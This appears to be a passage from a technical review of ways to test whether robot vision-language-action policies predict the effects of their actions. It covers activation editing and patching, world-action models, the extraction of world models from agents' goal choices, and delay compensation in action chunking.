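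After this edit, the decoded position is the same in every scene. Suppose the policy normally pushes harder when the cup stands on a rubber mat. If it does so because it predicts a shorter slide, it should now push equally hard on the mat and on a polished table. The network may contain other copies of the prediction, so the researcher trains a new probe on the edited states and repeats the edit until no new probe can decode the position.

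2. Copy activations from another run. Save the hidden states from scene A, then overwrite the same layer and token positions while the policy is acting in scene B. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching. The two scenes should differ in little except the predicted outcome. For instance, a heavy book might stand right behind the cup in scene A only. If the prediction guides the push, the policy should now push in scene B as if the cup were blocked. Copying only the part along w is more selective:

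   h′ = h + ((w·h from scene A − w·h) / |w|²) × w.

3. Add a vector that changes the predicted outcome. Choose a target position and set

   h′ = h + ((target − decoded position) / |w|²) × w.

This is the smallest change to h that makes the probe output the target. Since the change guarantees the probe's new output, only the commands can provide evidence of whether the policy uses the prediction.

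The expected change in the commands depends on what the policy uses the prediction for. Suppose the policy has been told to push the cup 5 cm and is about to do so, and the researcher raises the predicted displacement to 7 cm.

| What the edited direction encodes | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The predicted effect of the push under consideration | A shorter push, to correct the overshoot |
| An imagined future that the network converts into actions | A longer push, to reach 7 cm |
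| A tendency to move right | More movement to the right, even with no cup there |
| A leftover that nothing uses | No change |

Changing the prediction should therefore change the commands in opposite ways, depending on whether the policy uses a forward model for correction or passes a forecast to an inverse model. Showing that the commands changed is not enough to tell which one the policy does.

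### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The clearest worked example uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by "model-free" reinforcement learning, meaning that nobody had given it an explicit model of how the game works. The network has three layers with memory. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times per move.

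Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be one of the four directions or "never". The correct values depend on the rest of the episode, so the labels came from completed games. Probes that received only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that received the raw board. The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five moves before acting, the arrows matched its later behaviour more closely the longer it waited.

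To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The agent normally takes the short path. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short path, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle using the long path. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

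| Edited route | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often. Their results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across only five sets of vectors. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short path can make the agent leave it. The contrast is clearest for the box's route at layer 3.

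The evidence for planning comes from combining the probes with the edits. The probes alone could have decoded information that the agent did not use, and the edits alone could have worked by forcing single moves. But in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows on squares they had not edited also switched to the long route, as they would if the agent had made a new plan. Checkpoints from the first 50 million moves of training gave further support, because the agent began to benefit from extra waiting time at about the stage when its routes became easy to decode.

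The box arrows are close to a predicted effect, since they concern what will happen to an object. They also describe what the agent intends to do, and in Sokoban the two coincide because a legal push always moves the box one square. The agent carried out the edited route, as it should if the arrows represent a plan. The experiment didn't test whether the agent would abandon a push after an edit made the predicted result worse.

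### What changes with a robot

A Sokoban agent takes either the short path or the long one, but a robot's commands are continuous. Almost any edit to the hidden state will change them a little, so the researcher has to check whether the change has the right direction and size. The altered command also changes the next camera image. After a few steps, the edited and unedited robots are in different situations, and later differences between them reflect both the edit and the new observations.

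It therefore helps to compare the first action chunk with and without the edit, using the same observation, before looking at whole episodes. In Sokoban, the agent's memory carries an edit forward, but OpenVLA and π0 keep no hidden state between control steps, so the researcher has to repeat the edit at each one.

Some policies tolerate edits much better than others. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% under the same treatment that made OpenVLA collapse. Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse to OpenVLA's use of 256 bins for each number in a command, since a small error can move a number into a different bin. Failed attempts typically ended with the arm almost still, because near-zero commands left the image unchanged and the same image produced near-zero commands again. So if OpenVLA fails after an edit, the edit may have removed something useful or may have been too rough.

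### What researchers have edited in VLAs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, which outputs a sum of fixed vectors with weights that depend on the input. Each vector makes certain words more likely, so they could pick out groups of vectors related to "fast", "slow" or "up". They then held the weights of 10 or 20 such vectors at a constant value while OpenVLA performed ten long LIBERO tasks. The "fast" groups produced 27.7% more gripper movement on average than the "slow" ones.

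They also tried the method on a real arm with π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens. The "low" vectors made the arm carry a toy along a lower path, and the "slow" vectors reduced the speed of the commands. The "high", "fast" and random vectors made little difference. For the speed comparison, the robot executed only the unedited policy's commands, so every version of the policy received the same observations and their situations could not diverge. But speed and height are properties of the arm's own motion, so an edit can change them without changing any prediction about the toy.

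*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* used the third edit above, adding just enough of a probe's direction to bring the decoded value into a chosen range. In π0.5, this raised the share of attempts in which the robot grasped a coffee mug by its handle from 14% to 74%. When the robot had to choose between a banana and a metal fork for a blender, the edit raised the share of attempts in which it took the banana from 52% to 100% (50 attempts). The probes for grasp and object choice were trained on how earlier attempts turned out, so in a sense their directions encode the future, but only which action the robot will take and not what the action will do to the mug.

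Copying whole activations can change behaviour even more. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports overwriting π0.5's activations in one task with those recorded in another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the path of the recorded task, even though the scene was different. In a test on a real arm, the object was moved 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place. The robot still released at the recorded spot in all 50 attempts, sometimes after closing its gripper on air. The paper concludes that the activations encode a movement tied to fixed coordinates, with no concept of the task.

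The simulated result does not fully support that conclusion. The copied activations came from the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action positions. The network computes its output from those activations, so copying them comes close to copying the commands. One would therefore expect the movement to be replayed even if earlier layers had a detailed forward model. To look for such a model, a researcher would have to copy much less, from an earlier layer, between scenes with different predicted outcomes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching to locate a particular kind of processing in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but it studies language rather than the prediction of sensory effects.

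Jin and colleagues suppressed individual features that switched on or off around events such as a grasp or a release. This lowered OpenVLA's success rate, but single-feature edits had little effect on π0.5's vision-language model. They acknowledge that such edits cannot cleanly isolate a causal variable. A feature that switches on at the moment of grasping may describe the present rather than predict what comes next, and removing it may impair the policy in general.

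*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also describes 2026 work by Miao and colleagues that is more closely related to outcomes. They shifted one layer's activations towards those typical of successful attempts, and three policies succeeded more often. But those activations could reflect well-chosen movements rather than an expectation of success. None of these VLA studies changes a predicted effect of an action and checks whether the robot compensates.

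### Changing the future without changing the present

An edit meant to change the cup's represented future position can easily change its represented present position too, because the two are strongly correlated in most recordings. Suppose the probe directions for present and future position have equal length and a cosine of 0.8. Adding enough of the future direction to move the decoded future position by 5 cm then moves the decoded present position by 0.8 × 5 = 4 cm. If the gripper now reaches for the wrong place, the robot may just be reacting to the change in the cup's represented present position.

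One remedy is to remove the overlap by using the direction

v = future direction − 0.8 × present direction,

which leaves the present probe's output unchanged. The price is a larger edit. Moving the predicted position by the same 5 cm now takes a vector 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as long, which is more likely to produce a hidden state unlike any that the network normally computes. The policy may also encode the present in ways that the probe misses, so the corrected direction still needs controls.

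The usual control changes the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction, but this is a weak test. OpenVLA's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction and will hardly change whatever the policy uses. A stronger control is the difference between the hidden states of two randomly chosen scenes, scaled to the same length. The network's activations vary along such differences, so exceeding this control's effect is more informative than exceeding a random direction's.

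A researcher can also edit the policy's representation of the present. Shifting the cup's encoded current position by 5 cm should send the gripper to the wrong place. An edit that changes only the represented future should affect the push but not the approach. If both edits shift the approach in the same way, the future edit has probably changed the represented present too.

The best protection is to train the probes on scenes where the cup's starting position does not determine where it ends up. For example, the researcher can place a book behind the cup in half the scenes. The probe might then learn to detect books, so the researcher should use a book in some scenes and a rubber mat in others, then test the edit in scenes where something else stops the cup, such as a raised edge on the table. If editing along the same direction makes the robot adjust its push in all of these scenes, that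 direction more plausibly represents the cup's final position.

### Removing the future from joint video-action models

Joint video-action models hold the predicted future at its own token positions, so a researcher can remove or corrupt it without a probe. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, trained a policy to generate video as well as actions, but skipped the video when the robot was running. They compared its success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, with three variants:

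| Policy | Future generated at run time? | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions refined together | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Learning to predict video clearly helped, while generating it at run time made little difference. But these are four separately trained policies. In Fast-WAM, the action tokens could not use the future video tokens even during training, so dropping those tokens removes nothing that the actions ever used. *GlanceWAM* (2026) describes this kind of removal as lossless for that reason. The comparison shows that a policy can learn to act without an explicit prediction of the future, but not that a policy trained with one would ignore it. The experiment is impossible with some designs. According to *Physical AI*,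 the policy Seer computes its actions from predicted future states and cannot run without them.

The near-tie also depends on familiar conditions. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched policies with and without access to the future tokens. On standard LIBERO tasks, the policies with access scored 97.8% and those without scored 96.9%. When the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions changed, the scores were 67.7% and 53.8%. On tasks for which training had included video but no actions, they were 69.9% and 5.9%.

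Zhou and colleagues then changed a single trained policy at run time. It normally refines the future video from pure noise in ten passes, and they stopped after the first, leaving the video tokens as noise. In four tests on one LIBERO suite, completing the other passes never improved the success rate by more than 1.8 percentage points. The finished video was evidently unnecessary. Yet the training objective suggests that the first pass already involves a prediction. Like π0's action expert, the video part learns to output the difference between the noise and its target, here the future video. When the input is pure noise, it contains no information about the actual future, so the output with the lowest average error is

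noise − average of the futures that could follow the present image.

A network trained this way has to estimate that average in a single pass. The estimate might be a blurry picture, but the hidden states that produce it can still inform the actions. Two newer policies, described in *iWAM* (2026) and *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026), deliberately take features related to the future from one pass of a video model without generating the video.

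Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, corrupted the generated video of the future instead of removing it, using two trained policies whose actions can draw on that video. Mixing up to 50% noise into the video's encoded frames changed the actions by less than 1% and hardly affected success. Swapping the two future time slots, so that the later part came first, lowered success by 6 to 11 percentage points on familiar tasks with a humanoid robot, and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO tasks under changed conditions.

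This is direct evidence that the generated future influences the actions. Tang and colleagues conclude that its order in time matters more than its exact content. But the content test was mild, because a half-noisy encoding may still show clearly where the cup is going. Reversed sequences were also not in the networks' training data, so some of the failures may reflect general disruption. A more informative test would substitute a coherent future in which the cup ends up on the left instead of the right. If the robot then pushed left, its actions would be following the content of the generated future. That result would be consistent with an inverse model, but it would not show whether the policy can predict what a different push would do.

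If success stays the same after a researcher removes the predicted video, the robot didn't need that explicit prediction for those tasks, but it may still make other predictions. Training on video changes the weights that process the current image, so the hidden states for that image may encode where the cup is heading even if the network never generates a future frame. Success rates can also hide worse prediction, because a robot that misjudges a push can correct it after seeing the next image. For Fast-WAM, the next step would be to probe the hidden states of the current frame for the cup's future position, erase what the probe finds, and compare the length of the first push with and without the erasure, before any new image arrives.

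## Inferring predictions from behaviour alone

A researcher who cannot access a policy's hidden states, for example because the model is offered only as a hosted service, can still learn something about its predictions from the commands it issues. These commands are especially informative when the policy has to choose between goals and the better choice depends on what an action would do, or when it has to continue a movement from a camera image that is already out of date.

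### Choices that reveal a probability

Suppose a push makes a cup slide with probability p and otherwise tips it over. A robot can bet that the cup will slide at most five times in ten pushes, or that it will slide more than five times. If the robot picks the more likely bet, its choice shows whether the typical number of slides is above five. A researcher can then vary the threshold and estimate p from the point where the choice flips.

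In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues build on this idea to prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that the model can be calculated from the agent's choices. They were responding to an old dispute over whether intelligent behaviour requires internal representations of the world. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can emerge without them.

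The theorem assumes an environment with these properties:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that stay the same over time.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The agent observes the whole state.

The agent is a policy without randomness that maps the history and a goal to an action. It has to be reasonably competent. For every goal up to some depth n,

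P(success with this policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success with the best possible policy),

where δ is the agent's failure rate. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and δ = 1 demands nothing. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's architecture or training.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives, and a composite goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The robot's choice gives some information about its chances of success at each.

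For the cup, the extraction works as follows:

1. Choose the state (cup upright, gripper beside it), the action (push), the outcome (the cup slides) and some other action, such as a lift.
2. Pick a threshold k and give the agent this goal: "Either push first, and then have the cup slide at most k times in N further attempts, or lift first, and then have it slide more than k times." Between attempts, the agent has to put the cup back.
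3. Record the agent's first action, which shows which half of the goal it is pursuing.
4. Raise k until the first action changes from a lift to a push, and call that value k*.
5. Estimate p as (k* − ½) / N.

The researcher needs only the first action for each threshold, so the robot never has to carry out the N pushes.

Take p = 0.7 and N = 10. The number of slides then follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

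| k | At most k slides | More than k slides | Perfect agent's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lift |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lift |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

The choice flips at k* = 7, so the estimate is 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. Any value of p from about 0.65 to 0.74 would have produced the same flip, which limits how precisely ten attempts can measure p. The estimate is even less precise for a less competent agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose a half of the goal that is only half as likely to succeed as the other, so its choice could flip anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, giving estimates from 0.55 to 0.75.

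The general guarantee is

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening action adds one, so ten attempts have a depth of n = 21. In the example, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 for one with δ = 0.5. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if its failure rate holds for very long goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare outcomes, where even a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

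### Why immediate goals reveal so little

Choices about the next step are much less informative. Suppose an agent that always chooses perfectly has the goal "make the cup slide now" and pushes the cup instead of lifting it. This shows only that pushing is at least as likely to work as lifting. Both actions might work 90% of the time, or both might work 10% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, even if a policy chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, its choices put no limits on any individual transition probability. Choices for longer goals can limit these probabilities, because repetition turns a probability into a count that the researcher can compare with a threshold.

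A VLA instruction such as "push the cup to the right" takes many control steps to carry out, so it is not an immediate goal in this sense. It also doesn't involve the kind of counting that the extraction depends on.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of the settings.

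| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities from the agents that did well on average.

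Increasing the depth beyond about 100 hardly helped, probably because the remaining errors came from the agents themselves. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials typically gives an error of 0.03 to 0.04, about the size of the error that remained.

The agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and planned with them, but the extraction procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment is therefore a successful positive control, but it does not show what the procedure would find in a network trained to imitate demonstrations.

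### How far a VLA fits the theorem

VLAs violate most of the assumptions. A camera image doesn't show whether an opaque cup is full. A cup that falls and breaks can't return to its earlier state. π0's actions are partly random, although OpenVLA's need not be.

Two later papers relax some of these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose randomly. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also allow partial observation, provided that the researcher can restart the episode and recreate the same history. They find that slightly imperfect restarts add only a small error, which is encouraging for physical experiments, where researchers can't put a cup back in exactly the same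 place.

Competence across goals is a harder condition to meet. No ordinary robot dataset contains instructions like "push first, and then have the cup slide at most seven times in ten". A policy that responds to such an instruction with a push may be reacting only to the word "push".

Much simpler instructions also have little effect on many VLAs. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA trained with the instructions hidden succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that received them. The training and test scenes were so similar that the image was usually enough to identify the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that policies tested with several instructions for the same scene often did what was usual for that scene. A high benchmark success rate therefore doesn't show that a policy adapts its choices to its goals, and the extraction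 depends entirely on such adaptation.

A more realistic experiment would use two tasks that the policy already performs. Suppose the instruction is "slide the cup to the mark or put the block in the box". The researcher first measures how often the policy succeeds at each task on its own, then makes the box opening narrower or wider. If the policy switches to the cup at about the point where sliding the cup becomes more likely to succeed, its choices reflect the relative chances of success. To show that it predicts the effect of the push, the researcher should also change the chance of success with the cup, for instance by putting down a rubber mat, and check that the switching point moves accordingly.

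Even then, the policy might have learned the switch from demonstrators who avoided narrow openings. This explanation would be less plausible if the policy also made the switch with combinations of mats and openings that never appeared in the demonstrations.

### Disputes about what the theorem establishes

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect policy that chooses actions from the current state and goal alone will miss any given standard on some sufficiently deep goal. A single poorly learned action can ruin worst-case performance, even if the agent never needs that action for the tasks it does well.

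Richens and colleagues have a partial answer. They state the theorem for all goals up to depth n for simplicity, but the proof uses only a small set of those goals, and their experiment worked even with agents that failed at some goals. A researcher interested in pushes therefore needs a robot that is competent only at goals about pushes.

Lu and colleagues develop this into a procedure that checks one transition at a time. It asks the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1, and for failure rates below 0.5 it guarantees

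|estimate − p| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ),

with N as the number of attempts. For the cup with ten attempts and a perfect agent, the guaranteed error is 0.045, about a third of the earlier figure. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and certifies the agent only if its choices are consistent with that value. It can check a policy's knowledge of pushes against a rate measured in a simulator, but it cannot discover an unknown rate.

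A policy with only one goal may need much less information. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that policies optimal for a single reward do not contain full information about their environment. A robot that only pushes one kind of cup to one place is closer to this case than to the theorem's general agent.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) observes that results of this kind treat the agent as a mapping from a known task to a policy, and obtain the model by querying that mapping with different inputs. In the cup example, the estimate of 0.65 came from comparing choices under several goals, so a network could satisfy the theorem even if its hidden states never encode p while it carries out any one instruction.

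Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that it uses one to plan. They also aim to recover the true dynamics, whereas a researcher testing a robot may care more about what the policy predicts when it is wrong. For that purpose they offer a variant that assumes the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes, but the researcher has to assume that the agent has one.

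### Acting on an old image

The other behavioural test relies on large policies being slow. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, ran π0.5 on a robot that carried out a new action every 20 milliseconds. Computing an action chunk with their method took 97 milliseconds, and the network connection added 10 to 20. The robot therefore carried out about six actions between taking an image and receiving the chunk based on it.

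A robot can pause while its policy computes the next chunk of actions, but this makes its motion jerky. The alternative is asynchronous execution, in which the robot carries out committed actions from the previous chunk while the policy computes the next one. By the time the new chunk arrives, the arm and anything it has pushed are no longer where the image shows them.

Late sensory feedback creates the same difficulty for the brain, and a forward model would solve it the same way here. If the policy receives the old image and the committed actions, its next actions should suit the state that the committed actions will produce.

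Suppose the gripper has to reach a target 20 cm away, and four committed steps will each move it 2 cm. A policy that accounts for those steps plans another 20 − 8 = 12 cm, while one that ignores them plans the full 20 cm and overshoots by 8 cm. To tell which kind a policy is, the researcher keeps the image fixed, replaces the committed actions and adds up the movement in the new chunk.

| Each of the four committed steps | Total committed | Planned if the policy accounts for it | Planned if the policy ignores it | Resulting error |
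|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm forward | 8 cm | 12 cm | 20 cm | 8 cm too far |
| 1 cm forward | 4 cm | 16 cm | 20 cm | 4 cm too far |
| No movement | 0 cm | 20 cm | 20 cm | None |
| 1 cm back | −4 cm | 24 cm | 20 cm | 4 cm short |

A convenient summary is

compensation = −(change in planned distance) / (change in committed distance).

Compensation equals 1 for a policy that fully accounts for the committed actions and 0 for one that ignores them. If cutting the committed distance from 8 cm to 4 cm raised the planned distance from 12 cm to only 14 cm, compensation would be 0.5.

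The chunk must be long enough for the arm to reach the target. If the policy starts from random noise, the researcher should use the same starting noise for every set of committed actions, or average over many noise samples.

The arithmetic also holds only if each action is a displacement from the arm's current position. Some policies instead output absolute positions and can aim for the 20 cm mark whatever the committed actions are. Reaching the target would then not show whether the policy had compensated for those actions.

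### Real-time chunking

If the robot simply switches to the new chunk when it arrives, the arm can jerk from one path to another, for example when the old chunk was steering above an obstacle and the new one goes below it. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this jitter visibly reduces performance.

Black, Galliker and Levine introduced real-time chunking, which doesn't require retraining the policy. It fixes the committed actions at the start of the new chunk and has the policy fill in the rest using inpainting, a technique also used to fill in missing parts of pictures. At each refinement step, the software calculates how far the start of the draft chunk is from the committed actions and adjusts the whole draft to reduce the difference. It also nudges the draft towards the later actions of the old chunk, with a weight that fades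 towards the end of the overlap.

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 tasks in the physics simulator Kinetix that involve movements such as throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of zero to four steps. Real-time chunking tolerated delay better than the alternatives, and its lead grew as the delay increased. They also tested it on a two-armed robot with six tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match, and added up to 200 milliseconds of delay, which raised the total to about 16 steps. With real-time chunking, the robot completed work at the same rate as it did without the added delay. It became steadily slower when it stopped to wait, and averaging overlapping chunks shook the arms so much that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

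These results show that the method handles delay well, but a policy could achieve them without predicting where the committed actions lead. The inpainting makes the new actions fit the old ones, but *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) points out that the policy's visual information still comes from the old image. Most objects in the real tasks also stay still unless the robot moves them, so an old image is often good enough.

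For the delay test, a researcher can replace the fixed actions with others, and should then check that the new chunk begins with the substitutes, because the nudging is only approximate. The researcher should also set the weight on the old chunk's later actions to zero, since those actions reveal what the policy was planning before the substitution.

### Training on committed actions

A later version makes substitution easier. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulates the delay during training. The network receives an image and the first few actions of a demonstrated chunk, without noise, and learns to generate only the actions that follow. The number of given actions varies at random so that one policy can handle different delays. When the robot runs, the committed actions replace the demonstrated ones.

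In Kinetix, this version did better than inpainting at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at delays of zero and one. On a real robot, π0.6 built cardboard boxes and made espresso about equally well and fast with either method, but the trained version had a shorter delay of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for inpainting.

This is the most suitable of these systems for the delay test because it takes the committed actions as an ordinary input. Learning a forward model would also help it imitate the demonstrator. In training, the image shows the scene before the given actions, but the demonstrator chose the next actions in response to the scene after them. If the given actions pushed a cup, the right continuation depends on where the cup went, which the network could predict from the old image and the given actions.

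The Kinetix results are suggestive because actions in Kinetix are forces, so adding them up does not give the distance moved. But Black, Ren and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the better results, which is that it is hard to produce a consistent continuation by inpainting when many actions are fixed. They did not replace the committed actions with different ones, so their results cannot show whether the output would have shifted by the right amount.

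The network may also treat an inserted action as evidence, which is the error Ortega and colleagues describe. The given actions always came from the same demonstration as the continuation, so slow steps might suggest that the demonstrator was aiming for something nearby. The network would then plan a shorter movement when it should plan a longer one.

### VLASH and predictions made outside the policy

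Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, took another approach. Their software calculates where the arm will be when the new chunk takes over:

future arm position = current arm position + sum of the committed actions.

The policy receives this future position together with the old image. In the example, the software adds 0 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 cm, and the policy only has to plan from there. The policy needs extra training to do this, because Tang and colleagues found that current VLAs make too little use of the arm's position. They therefore paired each image with several later arm positions and the actions that followed each one, so that the policy could not work out the right actions from the image alone.

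In Kinetix, with a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% for simply switching chunks. The software could not estimate the robot's future state by adding up the actions, so it used the physics simulator as the forward model, running it ahead with fresh random noise.

On LIBERO, the differences were much smaller:

| Policy | No delay, standard method | VLASH, 1 step | VLASH, 2 steps | VLASH, 3 steps |
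|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| SmolVLA | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |

Tang and colleagues note that LIBERO scenes change slowly and that methods of handling delay perform similarly there. A good score on LIBERO under delay is therefore weak evidence of prediction. Fast tasks separate the methods better. π0.5 returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves with VLASH and none with the three other methods, which included real-time chunking.

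A researcher can still usefully test VLASH by giving the policy a false future position. If the software reports 6 cm instead of 8 cm, the policy should plan to move 14 cm instead of 12 cm. This would show that the policy uses a prediction about its arm, but the software makes that prediction.

Other systems also supply predictions of the scene. *EagleVLA* (2026) argues that the arm's future position does not reflect changes in the environment, and adds a trained module that predicts an encoding of the scene after the committed actions. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes an add-on that predicts the images and the arm's state at the time of execution. A positive result on either system would apply to the policy and the added module together. *EagleVLA*'s module could also serve as a positive control for the delay test, since it is meant to predict how the committed actions change the scene.

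By contrast, neither version of real-time chunking explicitly corrects for the arm's movement during the delay, according to *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026). Any correction must therefore come from what the policy has learned.

### How smooth continuation can pass for prediction

In normal operation, the committed actions come from the policy's own previous chunk, which was already heading for the target. If that chunk consisted of ten 2 cm steps, the six steps left after the four committed ones add up to 12 cm, which is the correct remaining distance. A policy will therefore appear to compensate if it finishes its old plan or repeats its last step six more times.

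Policies trained by imitation are prone to this kind of shortcut because demonstrators usually keep moving as they were, so continuing the previous motion is a good guess most of the time. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), a study of self-driving systems, describes how a model can appear to perform well while relying on spurious correlations in its data. It mentions hiding the record of past movement in half the training examples as one remedy.

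Well-chosen substitutes can distinguish between the explanations. As before, the target is 20 cm away in the old image, and the old chunk had six 2 cm steps left.

| Committed steps | Total | Accounts for the committed actions | Repeats the last step six times | Finishes the old chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 cm | 8 cm | 12 cm | 6 cm | 12 cm |
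| 1, 1, 1, 1 cm | 4 cm | 16 cm | 6 cm | 12 cm |

The top row, without substitution, cannot distinguish a policy that merely continues the motion from one that accounts for the committed actions. The bottom two rows end at the same speed but cover different distances, so a policy that merely continues the motion should respond to both in the same way. The first two rows cover the same distance but end at different speeds, so a policy that accounts for the committed actions should plan the same total for both.

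The researcher should measure the whole planned distance, not just the first few actions, because a good policy will also avoid sudden changes of speed. Its first actions after slow steps will therefore be slow even if it goes on to cover the full 16 cm.

### When the committed actions push something

So far, a policy could pass by adding up its own movements. That is useful for control, but it doesn't show whether the policy predicts effects on the scene. A test of that prediction must have the committed actions move an object and make the right next action depend on where the object ends up.

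Pushing a cup to a mark is a poor choice of task because the mark determines where the arm must stop, so the policy can plan the rest of the push from the arm's position alone. A better task is to pick up the cup after the committed actions have pushed it.

Suppose the old image shows an 8 cm wide cup, with its nearer edge 2 cm to the right of the gripper, so its centre is 6 cm to the right. Four committed steps move the gripper 8 cm to the right. In one version, the gripper stays low. It crosses the 2 cm gap and pushes the cup 6 cm, so the cup's centre is now 12 cm from the gripper's starting point. In the other version, the gripper is raised and passes over the cup without touching it. The policy then has to grasp the cup from above, at its centre. The horizontal part of its plan should be as follows:

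| What the policy does | After the low sweep | After the high sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the committed actions | 6 cm right | 6 cm right |
| Adds up its own movement but assumes that the cup stayed put | 2 cm left | 2 cm left |
| Predicts the effect on the cup | 4 cm right | 2 cm left |

The two sweeps have the same horizontal movement, so continuing the motion smoothly cannot produce the correct pattern. Assuming that the cup stops when the gripper stops is a simplification, so the researcher should take the true positions from simulator branches.

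A third case tests whether the policy has only learned a crude rule such as "after a low sweep, look further to the right". If the cup's nearer edge is 12 cm away, a low sweep of 8 cm never reaches it, so the policy should aim for the same place after either sweep. A policy must combine the scene with the action to get all these cases right.

In a further variation that distinguishes the systems, the gripper moves 4 cm right twice at table height and then 4 cm left twice. It finishes where it started, but it has pushed the cup 6 cm. VLASH would give its policy only the arm's final position, which is the same as if the arm had not moved, so the policy cannot respond correctly, however well it has learned the effects of pushing. A policy trained on the full sequence of committed actions has the necessary information.

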